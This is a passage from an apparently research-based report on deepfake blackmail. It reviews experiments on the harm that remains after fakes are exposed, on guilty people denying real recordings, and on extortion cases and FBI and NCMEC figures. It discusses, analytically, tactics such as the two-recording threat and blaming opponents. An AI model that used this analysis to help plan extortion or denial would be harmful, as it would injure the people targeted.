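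Other experiments have had mixed results on whether fake video does more harm than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text alone did not. Videos made with conventional editing did as much harm as deepfakes, which suggests that the added harm came from video and not from AI. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes a test of homemade deepfakes on 443 people. The videos gave some participants false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut their reported willingness to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

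The results may be mixed because most Americans interested in the primary already had an opinion of Warren. A video might do more harm to someone the audience knows little about. Existing opinions did affect how people judged real footage. Barari and colleagues included a genuine clip that caught Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of Republicans but only 20 percent of Democrats believed it was authentic.

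### After viewers learn that a video is fake

The best evidence on residual harm comes from three experiments in Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). Two used a scenario much like the principal's. Participants watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, appears to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. The fake version replaced the original actor's face with another actor's. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Viewers then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with zero meaning "impossible to say".

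The first experiment had 175 American participants, 75 of whom watched the fake after a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". They gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and thought Carter less suitable for a public position. The 52 who agreed that the video was a deepfake also gave an average guilt rating of 0.87. Just over half of them relied on what Carter said in the video to conclude that he was guilty.

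The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added the real video and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The control group's average was −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the fake video | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the fake was as damning as the real confession and raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, it still raised the rating by 0.91 points, so more than a third of the effect remained. In the last section's invented example, residual harm was a tenth of the additional loss from being believed. That looks low for a fake confession, although points on a rating scale don't translate directly into dollars.

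The general warning resembles what people pick up from news about deepfakes, so it is relevant to blackmail inflation. It made viewers less sure of Carter's guilt even when the video was real, but no more likely to call the video a deepfake. This is some evidence that publicity about deepfakes reduces the value of genuine compromising material. Clark and Lewandowsky cite similar results from *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022), in which educational warnings made people distrust real videos too. But the real confession remained damaging, since even viewers falsely warned that it was a deepfake gave Carter an average guilt rating of 1.29.

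The third experiment replaced the official with a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. An AI tool generated the fake confession from a three-minute clip of an actor telling an unrelated story. Among 223 British participants, the average rating was 1.04 for those who watched the fake after a warning and 2.00 for those who watched the real confession without a warning.

These results may overstate residual harm. The analysis groups "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together, so some people counted as accepting the warning may still have thought the video had a fair chance of being real. Their judgments could then reflect remaining belief in the video, which better evidence could remove. The experiments also asked people to judge a fictional character in a fictional deepfake. Some may have answered as they would about a character in a film, whose confession counts within the story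 even though an actor spoke it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, though they saw no sign of it in participants' written explanations.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, got a similar result from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. All participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman claiming she saw a local politician driving the car. The politician never appears, so a forger could harm someone this way without their picture or a sample of their voice. Warned participants thought the politician less guilty than unwarned participants did, but guiltier than people who never saw the video. In one version, a voiceover introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The voiceover and the warning together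 cut the video's effect on guilt ratings by only about half. Warned participants were told that the content was "likely to be false", which left some room for reasonable doubt about whether it was.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using a discredited accusation when they have no other explanation for what happened. The warning did not identify another driver. If this is right, the principal might do better to explain who made the recording and why than to say only that it is fake, though Spearing and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether explaining the motive helps.

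Forgetting is a less likely explanation. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each labeled as real or as a deepfake. Afterward, participants correctly remembered 93.8 percent of the deepfakes and 84.2 percent of the real clips. People can therefore remember a label for a short time but may still think worse of the person in the video.

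Hameleers and three co-authors tested the effects of political deepfakes on more than 3,000 adults, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). In 2021, they showed Americans a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters and Dutch participants a deepfake of a moderate politician making an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than real speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still fell. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage disappeared within a week.

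More encouragingly for targets, Dan found that a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm from the fake scandals and sometimes eliminated it. A longer correction may work better than a one-line warning, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Hameleers and his co-authors also used point-by-point refutations. Their fakes were speeches so out of character that few people believed them. Perhaps a fact-check can undo the harm that comes from belief but does little to change a viewer's immediate dislike of what they saw.

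*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), which reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the US and the Netherlands, supports the idea that a fake can do damage without being believed. A plausible deepfake of a prominent Democrat was much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more to undermine the politician. Lucas, one of the researchers behind the Warren experiment, had by contrast argued from detection rates that a more controversial fake is less credible and therefore less likely to cause a scandal. In the model, a wilder accusation has a lower *q* but a higher *L*, and perhaps a higher *S*, so the most believable lie is not always the best one for a forger.

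### Sexual images that viewers know are synthetic

Residual harm should matter most for sexual images, but experiments on them seldom measure how people treat a woman after seeing such an image of her, which is what a blackmail target fears. Kugler and Pace came closest when they asked people how harmful they considered different deepfakes. Labeling a video as fake reduced the harm people saw in nonsexual deepfakes but not in sexual ones. This fits the earlier prediction that warning the public does little against forged nudes. However, people can judge that a woman has been seriously harmed without thinking less of her, and that judgment could make them more sympathetic.

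Some people do judge the victims themselves. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ*, 321 participants read short accounts of sexual deepfake abuse. The accounts varied in whether the abuser had used the victim's face or body and whether they described her as a sex worker. Participants blamed some victims more than others and expected those victims to suffer less harm, although they considered the acts equally criminal. Eaton (2025) found that US participants thought a sexualized deepfake harmed a Black woman less than it harmed a white or Asian woman. A target's residual harm may therefore depend partly on her audience's prejudices.

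*AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians' Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* measured reputation more directly. In this experiment, 1,904 Americans saw images of a fictitious politician in an imitation social media feed. Explicit deepfakes lowered their opinion of the politician's trustworthiness and competence and made them less willing to vote for him or her. The damage was greater when the politician was a man, which surprised the researchers. The drop in ratings is an uncertain guide to *S*, because we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from viewers who thought the images were real.

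*There is nothing fake about the harm* reports interviews with victims, in which women describe anxiety, shame and strained family relationships. For some, the continuing possibility that someone might create or share images was enough to cause lasting anxiety. The model includes only the harm from release, so it omits this anxiety, which a target would also pay to escape.

### Audiences who know the target

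A blackmailed person usually fears the reaction of people she knows, such as her husband or colleagues, but participants in these experiments judged politicians and strangers. Familiarity may help people detect fakes. Spearing and colleagues gave the same synthetic witness either a British or an Indian accent, and their British participants thought the British version was more likely to be fake. They suggest that flaws are easier to notice in a familiar accent. If so, a husband should have an even better chance of noticing that a recording doesn't quite sound like his wife. He may also know where she was when it was supposedly made, and he can ask her about it.

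But people close to the target could also do her more damage if they believe the fake, or even half believe it. In the Pelosi study, opinions of the politician fell most among people who had supported her beforehand, since opponents already thought poorly of her. Similarly, a friend who has always thought well of the principal has more respect to lose than a parent who never liked her.

Participants in an experiment can call Carter "maybe" guilty without having to act on it, but a school board that is unsure about the principal still has to decide whether to keep her. The closest measure of how an employer might decide is whether participants thought Carter was suitable for a public position, and here warned viewers were clearly harsher than the control group. Those viewers had never met Carter and had no record of his work. A board that has employed the principal for ten years might give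 her the benefit of the doubt, but one hiring her for the first time knows little more about her than the participants knew about Carter.

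## Experiments on whether people can deny genuine material

A guilty person who appears in a real recording can deny it just as an innocent person would deny a fake, and benefits if people believe the lie. Researchers have measured this benefit, called the liar's dividend, in only a few experiments, mostly with politicians. The results conflict for video, which deepfakes ought to have made easier to deny.

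### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The study's *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* names them as Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, both Democrats, and Tim James and Todd Akin, both Republicans. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer active to avoid influencing how anyone voted.

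In four of the experiments, some participants heard nothing more from the politician, while others read a denial that the researchers had written for him. One version appealed to general doubt. Williamson summarizes it in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other blamed the politician's opponents and told his supporters that they knew who was on their side. Both imitate statements by real politicians.

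Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Schiff and colleagues combined the answers into one score and measured changes to it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium. In two of the experiments, one in 2021 and one in 2022, some participants read about the scandal and others saw it on video.

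| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything could be fake | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| My opponents did this | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial.

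The written reports were transcripts of the videos, so both groups received the same words. Schiff and colleagues think people find video harder to dismiss, but they mention another possible reason for the difference. The politician only had to say that a written story was false, whereas he had to say that a video was a deepfake, which means that somebody went to the trouble of making one.

The evidence that denying a video doesn't work is also less clear than the several insignificant results suggest. The supporting material reports the 2022 results again without the donation question, since few people would donate to any politician. On this measure, the two denials together raised support by about 0.11 standard deviations after a video, compared with 0.23 after a written report. Denying a video may therefore raise support about half as much as denying a written report, and experiments of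 this size could easily miss an effect that small.

Party loyalty mattered less than the researchers expected. After a written report, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. However, Washington University in St. Louis quotes Lucas as concluding from the Warren experiment that people are more likely to doubt a scandal about their own party, whatever the evidence. In the denial experiments, members of the other party typically moved from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing, which would not win him many votes.

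### Support can rise without a change in belief

In three of the four experiments that compared denial with silence, denial did not significantly change belief in the scandal, although Schiff and colleagues had expected denials to work mainly by making people doubt it. The wording of the question may explain this. Participants were asked whether they believed "the story about the politician", and some may have thought this meant his claim to be a victim of misinformation.

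In the last experiment, 2,838 people answered a clearer question about whether the politician really said the words. Without a denial, 44 percent believed that he did, compared with 36 percent after the appeal to general doubt and 35 percent after the attack on opponents. Each denial therefore reduced the share of believers by about a fifth, and more people chose the middle of the scale. Everyone had read a written report, so the experiment did not measure how many people would stop believing a recording.

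Support rose even in the experiments where belief hardly changed, which suggests that denial also works in some other way. Schiff and colleagues suggest that voters may see a politician who calls a story "fake news" as strong, or as someone who shares their distrust of the media. In the model of when a target pays, such a denial would reduce *L*, the additional loss if the audience believes the material, without changing *q*, the credibility of the material. This would do little for the school principal, because a board that still thinks she took a bribe is unlikely to think better of her for criticizing the press.

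Some of the answers look careless. In an experiment from April 2021, people who believed the politician's denial were just as likely as everyone else to believe the scandal, even though the two beliefs conflict. Only 39 percent of that sample passed both attention checks. The gains in support were similar or larger among people who passed, so inattention probably did not create the dividend, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the exact belief figures.

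### Plain denials, apologies and fact-checks

People could say "I never said that" long before deepfakes, so the important comparison for blackmail inflation is between this plain denial and one that appeals to modern doubt about whether material is genuine. Schiff and colleagues tested both in October 2021 with 2,996 people, who read about a scandal and then read an apology, a plain denial or an appeal to general doubt.

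Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the appeal to doubt than after the apology. Support after the plain denial was not significantly higher than after the apology, but the two denials differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Fewer people believed the scandal after either denial than after the apology, as expected, since the apology confirmed it.

Schiff and colleagues conclude that liars today may gain little more than liars always have. They also allow that plain denials may have become more effective now that people know about fake news. An experiment run in 2021 cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody ran the same test on an audience that had never heard of fake news. Still, the strongest evidence for a liar's dividend comes from written scandals, which people could deny before AI existed.

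Another test examined whether a fact-check would undo the benefit. After the appeal to general doubt, some participants read a statement, supposedly from a non-partisan organization, confirming that the politician had made the comments. The denial alone had raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and this gain disappeared with the fact-check. But the original gain was barely distinguishable from chance, so the fact-check had little to remove.

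More surprisingly, the politicians did not clearly lose support by lying. After the fact-check, their support was about the same as if they had said nothing. If this held for blackmail targets, a guilty person would have little to lose by denying the material. But the participants were judging politicians who had left public life, and an employer may well care more about being lied to directly than voters care about a politician lying to reporters.

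### A larger effect with video in Germany

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel challenge the conclusion that video is hard to deny. They point out that participants in the American experiments had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and that people tend to believe what they have come across before. A blackmailer would rarely benefit from this, because his audience has normally never seen the recording. If this objection is right, a secret video would be easier to deny than the American results suggest.

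The researchers ran their own experiment in early 2024, using clips that a German audience was unlikely to know. The 182 participants were mostly students. Each watched a genuine video of an American state politician slurring their words, accompanied by a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized. Finally, they rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7 and judged whether the video was technically manipulated, on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning "undecided".

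| Rating | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, Connecticut politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated, Texas politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video manipulated, Connecticut politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation. That is roughly ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found with written scandals, although they measured support, not leadership. Taken at face value, this result would mean that a politician caught on video should always claim that the video is a deepfake.

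Nobody in the experiment saw the video without a response, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the deepfake claim helping the politicians and how much from the apology hurting them. An apology rules out innocent explanations for slurred speech, such as illness, medication or exhaustion. If viewers who read no response would have rated the politicians at 4.2, the deepfake claim gained them nothing and the apology caused the whole gap. If those viewers would have rated them at 3.0, the whole gap is a liar's dividend. Grohmann and colleagues suggest adding a condition with no response in future experiments.

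Their analysis of why the ratings differed gives some support to the first explanation. Of the 1.22 points separating the two groups, they attribute only 0.20 to the greater belief that the video was fake. The damage done by admitting drunkenness is an obvious candidate for the other five-sixths. This split is only an estimate, since some viewers may have called the video fake because they liked the politician.

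Grohmann and colleagues defend the comparison with apology by arguing that, before deepfakes, someone caught on video had no realistic way to deny it and usually apologized. This is a reasonable point. Deepfakes help a guilty person to the extent that her best response now is better than her best response before. But if saying nothing was already better than apologizing, the comparison overstates how useful deepfakes are to her.

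The experiment shows that a false claim can make people doubt a real video, because the deepfake claim raised the manipulation ratings for both clips by about a point. Even with this claim, viewers of the Connecticut clip were undecided on average. Oddly, viewers of the Texas clip were undecided even after reading an apology for it. Some may have suspected a cruder edit, such as slowing the clip down, or may not have read the apology carefully.

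### When someone else calls the recording fake

A denial is more convincing when it comes from someone with nothing to gain. Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested this kind of denial in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*. They showed 788 Dutch people a genuine video in which the European politician Frans Timmermans argues for action on climate change. Some then read a bogus fact-check that called the video a deepfake made by the climate lobby. Others read a milder one that said the video contained inaccurate claims, and a comparison group read neither.

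Both fact-checks made people find the video less credible. In a pilot study with 108 people, its credibility averaged 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, yet it lowered the video's credibility about as much, so an audience can apparently doubt both a recording and the person who denies it.

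Three days later, people who had read a fact-check still rated the video as less credible than those who never read one. A fact-check that arrived only after three days worked too, which could help a target who needs time to find someone to vouch for her. The data are somewhat noisy, since two groups that had received identical treatment at the start already differed significantly in how credible they found the video.

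But support for the climate policy did not change, even though viewers trusted the video less. In the American experiments, many people still believed the scandal but thought better of the politician. A blackmail target would usually need people to change both their belief in the material and their opinion of the target. The Dutch video was also an ordinary speech with nothing embarrassing in it, so it can't show whether doubt would have protected Timmermans from a scandal.

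Clark and Lewandowsky tested a situation closer to blackmail by telling some viewers that a genuine confession was a deepfake. In the experiment with John Carter, the official who admits to taking a bribe, the false warning removed about a third of the confession's effect on guilt ratings. In the later experiment with the vegan influencer, the warning reduced the average rating from 2.00 to 1.56, but the difference was not statistically significant.

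Their experiments also allow a comparison between true and false warnings. Viewers used the same scale, from −3 to +3, to rate both guilt and whether each video was a deepfake.

| Video | No warning | "This is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, real | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Carter, fake | 0.27 | 1.88 |
| Influencer, real | −0.60 | −0.39 |
| Influencer, fake | Not reported here | 0.76 |

Viewers believed the same warning more when it was true. In the influencer's case, a flat statement that the real video was a deepfake hardly changed anyone's mind. Viewers of the AI version presumably noticed something wrong with it once they had a reason to look. This gave innocent people an advantage over liars, but the advantage depended on the fakes having visible flaws.

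### Whether denial works better as fakes improve

In theory, denial should work better as forgery becomes easier, because each recording is then weaker evidence. The American experiments provide slight evidence for this. When the scandal was on video, blaming opponents had no effect on support in February 2021 but raised it in November 2022. Over the same period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent to 8 percent.

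However, if awareness of deepfakes had caused the change, the appeal to general doubt should also have become more effective, but it still had no significant effect on video. Schiff and colleagues offer two other explanations. The later experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high, and it recruited people through a different company. Those recruits were more attentive, with 96 percent passing both attention checks, compared with 44 percent in 2021.

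Blaming opponents may also have worked because it gave viewers an explanation for why the video existed. Spearing and colleagues suggested something similar about false accusations, which people may keep relying on when they have no other explanation for what happened. A guilty principal might therefore do better to accuse a colleague who wanted her job than to say that anything can be faked these days.

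The later experiments do not form a trend. Grohmann and colleagues found a large effect in 2024, but only in comparison with an apology. Clark and Lewandowsky's false warning had less effect in their last experiment, planned in September 2024, than in the one they planned in April 2023. Those two experiments used different videos, accusations and countries, so the drop does not show that audiences have become harder to fool. None of these studies included the direct test, which would be to vary how good the audience believed fakes to be while keeping the recording and the denial the same.

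These studies also do not test whether people can deny an audio recording, which is what the principal would need to do. Schiff and colleagues list audio as an open question. A voice recording might be easier to deny than a video because listeners have no face or lips to examine, but this is a guess.

As fakes improve and their visible flaws disappear, viewers will have less reason to treat a true warning differently from a false one, and innocent people could lose the advantage they had in the influencer experiment. Liars would gain only if audiences also became more willing to doubt real recordings.

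Publicity about deepfakes may help guilty people even if they make no denial. In the Carter experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist helped the real confessor nearly as much as a false warning about his own video, and the difference was not significant. A target may therefore get much of the benefit from publicity alone, and her own denial may add little.

Individual denials, by contrast, do not seem to make the public more distrustful. In the American experiments, denials had no significant effect on general trust in the media compared with silence. In Germany, trust was about the same after a deepfake claim as after an apology. But participants were exposed only once, and trust in the media is not the same as trust in an anonymous recording.

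### What denial is worth to a blackmail target

The belief figures from the last American experiment can go into the model of when a target pays. Suppose again that being believed would cost the target an additional $100,000, that residual harm is $10,000, and that payment lowers the chance of release by 30 percentage points. If the material's credibility is 44 percent without a denial, she should pay at most $16,200. If a denial would reduce it to 36 percent, she should pay at most $13,800. The denial would therefore reduce the threat's value by about 15 percent, but a demand for $5,000 still looks worth meeting.

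Those figures come from written reports. A blackmailer with a genuine video is probably in a stronger position, at least if the American results are a better guide than the German ones. Denial has so far worked most reliably against text, which anyone could always forge. This fits poorly with blackmail inflation, which implies that AI should reduce the value of recordings most.

If audiences are reluctant to believe someone who says a real video is fake, they may be just as reluctant when the claim is true. Schiff and colleagues note that politicians who rebut actual deepfakes may find "no truth-teller's dividend either". An innocent target would then be in nearly as much trouble as a guilty one, and a forger could demand nearly as much from her as a blackmailer with a real video could.

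Being able to deny the material lowers what a target will pay only if she expects the denial to work. These experiments measured how audiences reacted, but none measured how well people expected a denial to work.

A blackmailer with two recordings can also prepare for a denial by releasing the weaker one, waiting for the target to call it a deepfake, and then threatening to release the other. The fact-checking result suggests that releasing the second recording might only leave her where she would have been if she had kept quiet. But that result concerns voters, and a school board that might have forgiven an awkward conversation could dismiss the principal for lying about it.

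The scandals in the experiments involved offensive remarks, apparent drunkenness, a bribe and a hamburger, but none involved intimate images, which blackmailers often use. Denying such an image does not reduce its residual harm. If that harm were $40,000 instead of $10,000, the same denial would reduce the most the victim should pay only from $25,200 to $22,800.

Private people may also find denial easier or harder than politicians do, since they have no party to rally behind them but may have loyal friends. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates how far loyalty can go by examining public reactions to a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, supposedly discussing operations with a deputy. People generally distrusted the posts that shared it, mostly because the accusation clashed with their politics. Some thought the recording was real and still rejected what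 the posts said about it. People who reason like this would probably have defended him against a genuine recording too.

A husband shown a compromising recording of his wife may be influenced by loyalty, but he also has other ways to judge it. Unlike the participants in these experiments, he can question her, and if the recording is genuine, he may recognize the hotel room from a trip she told him was for work.

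## Extortion cases and complaint figures

Real extortion cases provide some evidence about how people decide whether to pay a blackmailer, a decision that nobody faced in the experiments on belief and denial. The best-documented cases involving private people concern sexual images, which may be genuine, fabricated or nonexistent.

### Threats with no material

In 2018, spammers began sending emails claiming to have compromising photos or videos of the recipient. They threatened to send these to the recipient's contacts unless the recipient paid them in Bitcoin. The spammers had no such photos or videos, so these campaigns show how much money they could raise through fear alone.

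In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) traced the payments through Bitcoin's public ledger, which records every transaction. They started with 4.34 million of these emails, which a company's spam filter had caught between October 2018 and February 2019. They collected the Bitcoin addresses in the emails, looked for other addresses that probably belonged to the same owners, and filtered out unrelated transactions. They estimated that the spammers received at least $1.3 million in 11 months, and that one person or group probably controlled the money from most of the campaigns. The filter had stopped every email in the collection, so the money must have come from people who received other copies.

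Very few recipients need to pay for this to be profitable. IBM security researchers found that the emails demanded between $250 and $550. If most payments fell in that range, $1.3 million represents roughly 2,400 to 5,200 payments. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite prices of $100 to $500 for sending a million spam emails, so a spammer who demands $500 covers even the higher price if one recipient in a million pays. *Clean Up the Mess* (2024), a study of Bitcoin addresses reported for abuse, attributes $1.9 million to sextortion and likewise concludes that few recipients pay but that the huge number of emails makes up for it.

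These totals are uncertain. Researchers rarely find every address that criminals use, so they usually treat their estimates as minimums. But *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) compared 15 methods and found that the estimates are not always too low.

Refusing to pay never led to release, because the spammers had nothing to release. The chance of release after a refusal, *r* in the model of when a target pays, was therefore zero, and paying was worth nothing. The people who paid had overestimated *r*. They were also wrong about what they were buying, because even a spammer with real videos would not have known whose to delete. The spammers reused their Bitcoin addresses, so they couldn't easily tell who had paid. IBM's researchers found one address in 3 million messages.

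An email like this is probably most frightening to people who think such a video could exist. A fabricated image can frighten people who know the event never happened, because they can see that the sender has something to release.

### Cases with fabricated sexual images

*Scammers using deepfake nude images to demand money from victims in Singapore* (Cabael, 2024) describes three men, identified by pseudonyms, whom blackmailers threatened with deepfakes. The sums are in Singapore dollars.

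Joel, a 25-year-old student, received a fake explicit video of himself in 2023, a few days after he clicked on a fraudulent email about a scholarship. The blackmailers wanted $700 and said they had the contacts of his relatives, friends and colleagues. Joel knew the video was a deepfake but thought it looked realistic. He paid and pleaded with them to delete it, but they asked for more. By the time he stopped, he had paid $2,200 (about US$1,600) in three transfers. "I realised there was no stopping," he said. He told his brother, who suggested going to the police.

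Joel's first payment may have been reasonable. Paying $700 makes sense for someone who thinks it lowers the chance of release by 30 percentage points and that release would do more than about $2,300 worth of harm. An explicit video sent to everyone he knows could easily do that much. The second demand should have lowered his estimate of how much paying would help, because it showed that the blackmailers' promise was worth little. They also now knew that he was willing to pay.

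Sam and John, both 21, met the same woman on a dating app in June 2024. After a video call with each of them, she threatened to circulate a fake nude. She asked Sam for $2,000, and he paid because he feared that nobody would believe him. John ignored her demand for $1,000. He said his conscience was clear, and he had read online that scammers usually don't carry out their threats because they only want money.

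Both men knew their pictures were fabricated, but they had different expectations about what other people would believe. Two cases can't establish how often innocent people feel safe enough to refuse, but these show that innocence alone doesn't determine whether they do.

One of John's friends received the fake before John received the threat. Sending it to one person makes a threat credible, and the blackmailer can still threaten to send it to everyone else. It also put her at a disadvantage, because the friend contacted John about the picture, which gave him an early chance to explain.

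In Bhadohi, a town in northern India, police in 2026 were investigating a cyber cafe operator and his brother, who allegedly made obscene images of a woman from her social media photos. They got 50,000 rupees from her and threatened further exposure, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Obscene Images Used for Blackmail in Uttar Pradesh*, a short machine-written summary of news coverage. The woman paid even though police can find a local shopkeeper much more easily than a stranger on a dating app, which in theory gives a target a strong counterthreat of reporting him.

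Demands can be much larger when the target is well known. In January 2026, an unknown person demanded $50,000 from an Iraqi-Tunisian artist over a fabricated explicit video, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Used in Extortion Attempt Against Arab Artist* (2026).

### Debt collection in Russia

People claiming to be debt collectors have also used fabricated images to demand money. In October 2026, a Moscow woman who had fallen behind on her loans began receiving fake intimate pictures of herself every day, along with such demands. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ раздел должницу за просроченный кредит*, notes that the story comes from a single post on the messaging service Telegram. It is unclear whether the senders worked for her creditors, and there is no sign that they sent the pictures to anyone else. Серегина (2026), in *Коллекторы начали шантажировать должников фото, сгенерированными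 ИИ*, covered the case for the state broadcaster's site Vesti but apparently relied on the same Telegram channel, so the article does not independently confirm the story.

Antipov also describes an earlier case, from June 2025, in which debt collectors in the city of Orenburg threatened to spread a fabricated video about the daughter of a woman who owed 100,000 roubles. The woman complained to the bailiffs, who supervise debt collection in Russia, and a court fined the company 300,000 roubles. Reporting the threat worked here because it came from a registered company that the authorities could identify and punish.

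Ярощук (2026), in *Должнице разослали фейковое порно с её сестрой*, describes a case from November 2026 involving a woman who took out a loan of 20,000 roubles. She said the money came from a private individual and she didn't know where to repay it. About six weeks later, her colleagues and grandmother began receiving fake explicit pictures of her, with demands that varied between 100,000 and 200,000 roubles. The senders then fabricated a video of her older sister and sent it to the woman's colleagues and friends. After she wrote about this on social media, other people told her the same thing had happened to them.

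In the usual exposure threat, the target pays to prevent a release. In this case the release came first and continued, so payment could at best have stopped the next one. This method suits forgers, who can make new images after each release and move on to the target's relatives. It also depends less on whether people believe the images, since a grandmother who is sure they are fake still has to receive them.

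### Using a claimed picture to obtain real ones

Some extortionists demand images instead of money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes cases in which a stranger's first message to a child is a threat. The stranger claims to have a revealing picture already and threatens to share it unless the child sends more. That picture may be fabricated or may not exist, but a child who complies gives the stranger a real one.

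Chesney and Citron predicted this use of deepfakes. In the model, genuine material usually gives a blackmailer more leverage than a forgery, so a victim who gives in to the first threat by sending a real picture faces a stronger second threat from the same person. Paying money instead doesn't make the blackmailer's material more believable.

Other offenders have stopped trying to obtain real images. In *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*, Desai (2026) reports an October warning from Cybertip.ca, Canada's national tipline for the online sexual exploitation of children. Offenders used to trick or coerce young people into sharing images, but the tipline says they are "increasingly bypassing this step" and fabricating the images. Many of the young people who contacted the tipline had paid. The warning is evidence of a new pattern, but Cybertip.ca gave no number of cases,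 so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

### What the official figures count

Official statistics on sextortion mostly count all threats together, without separating genuine images from fabricated ones. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that runs a national reporting system, the CyberTipline, received more than 80,000 reports, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, received more than 3,300 reports, 86 percent of them from males, according to its *Swipe right for sextortion*.

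These figures can't be added together. The FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC in 2025, so some cases probably appear in both American totals. Most of NCMEC's sextortion reports also come from technology companies, which may notice cases that victims never report, whereas the FBI relies on people filing complaints.

The FBI's extortion figures are the closest thing to an official count of fabricated material. Of 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, 1,764, or about 2 percent, mentioned AI. Reported losses were $2.9 million in the complaints that mentioned AI and $122.5 million across all extortion complaints.

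That 2 percent could be too high as a measure of blackmail with fabricated images, because extortion includes other crimes, such as fake kidnappings in which criminals send a family altered photos of a relative. Scammers can also use AI in sextortion without faking nudes. eSafety describes some who use it to invent attractive online characters and remove spelling mistakes from their messages, to get genuine nudes from the target. The figure could also be too low, because someone threatened with a fake might call it "edited" without mentioning AI, and the FBI would then have no reason to count the complaint as related to AI.

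NCMEC's AI figures are even easier to misread. It received 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI division and concerned possible abuse material in training data. About 182,000 others involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC doesn't say how many of these offenders threatened anybody. Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) cites a 1,325 percent increase in NCMEC's reports involving generative AI between 2023 and 2024, which calls for the same caution.

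Trends are also hard to establish. NCMEC (2026) reports that financial sextortion, where the demand is for money, rose from more than 36,000 reports in 2024 to more than 50,000 in 2025. A 2024 law widened what American technology companies must report, so part of the increase may reflect better reporting. The FBI's tables for people aged 60 and over have no 2023 or 2024 figures for complaints that mention AI, because the FBI did not record that label in those years. In the same tables, extortion complaints fluctuated, rising from 5,396 in 2023 to 12,618 in 2024 and then falling to 9,111 in 2025, while reported losses more than doubled in 2025.

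The FBI does break down sextortion by age. The last column of the table divides each group's losses by its number of complaints.

| Age | Sextortion complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
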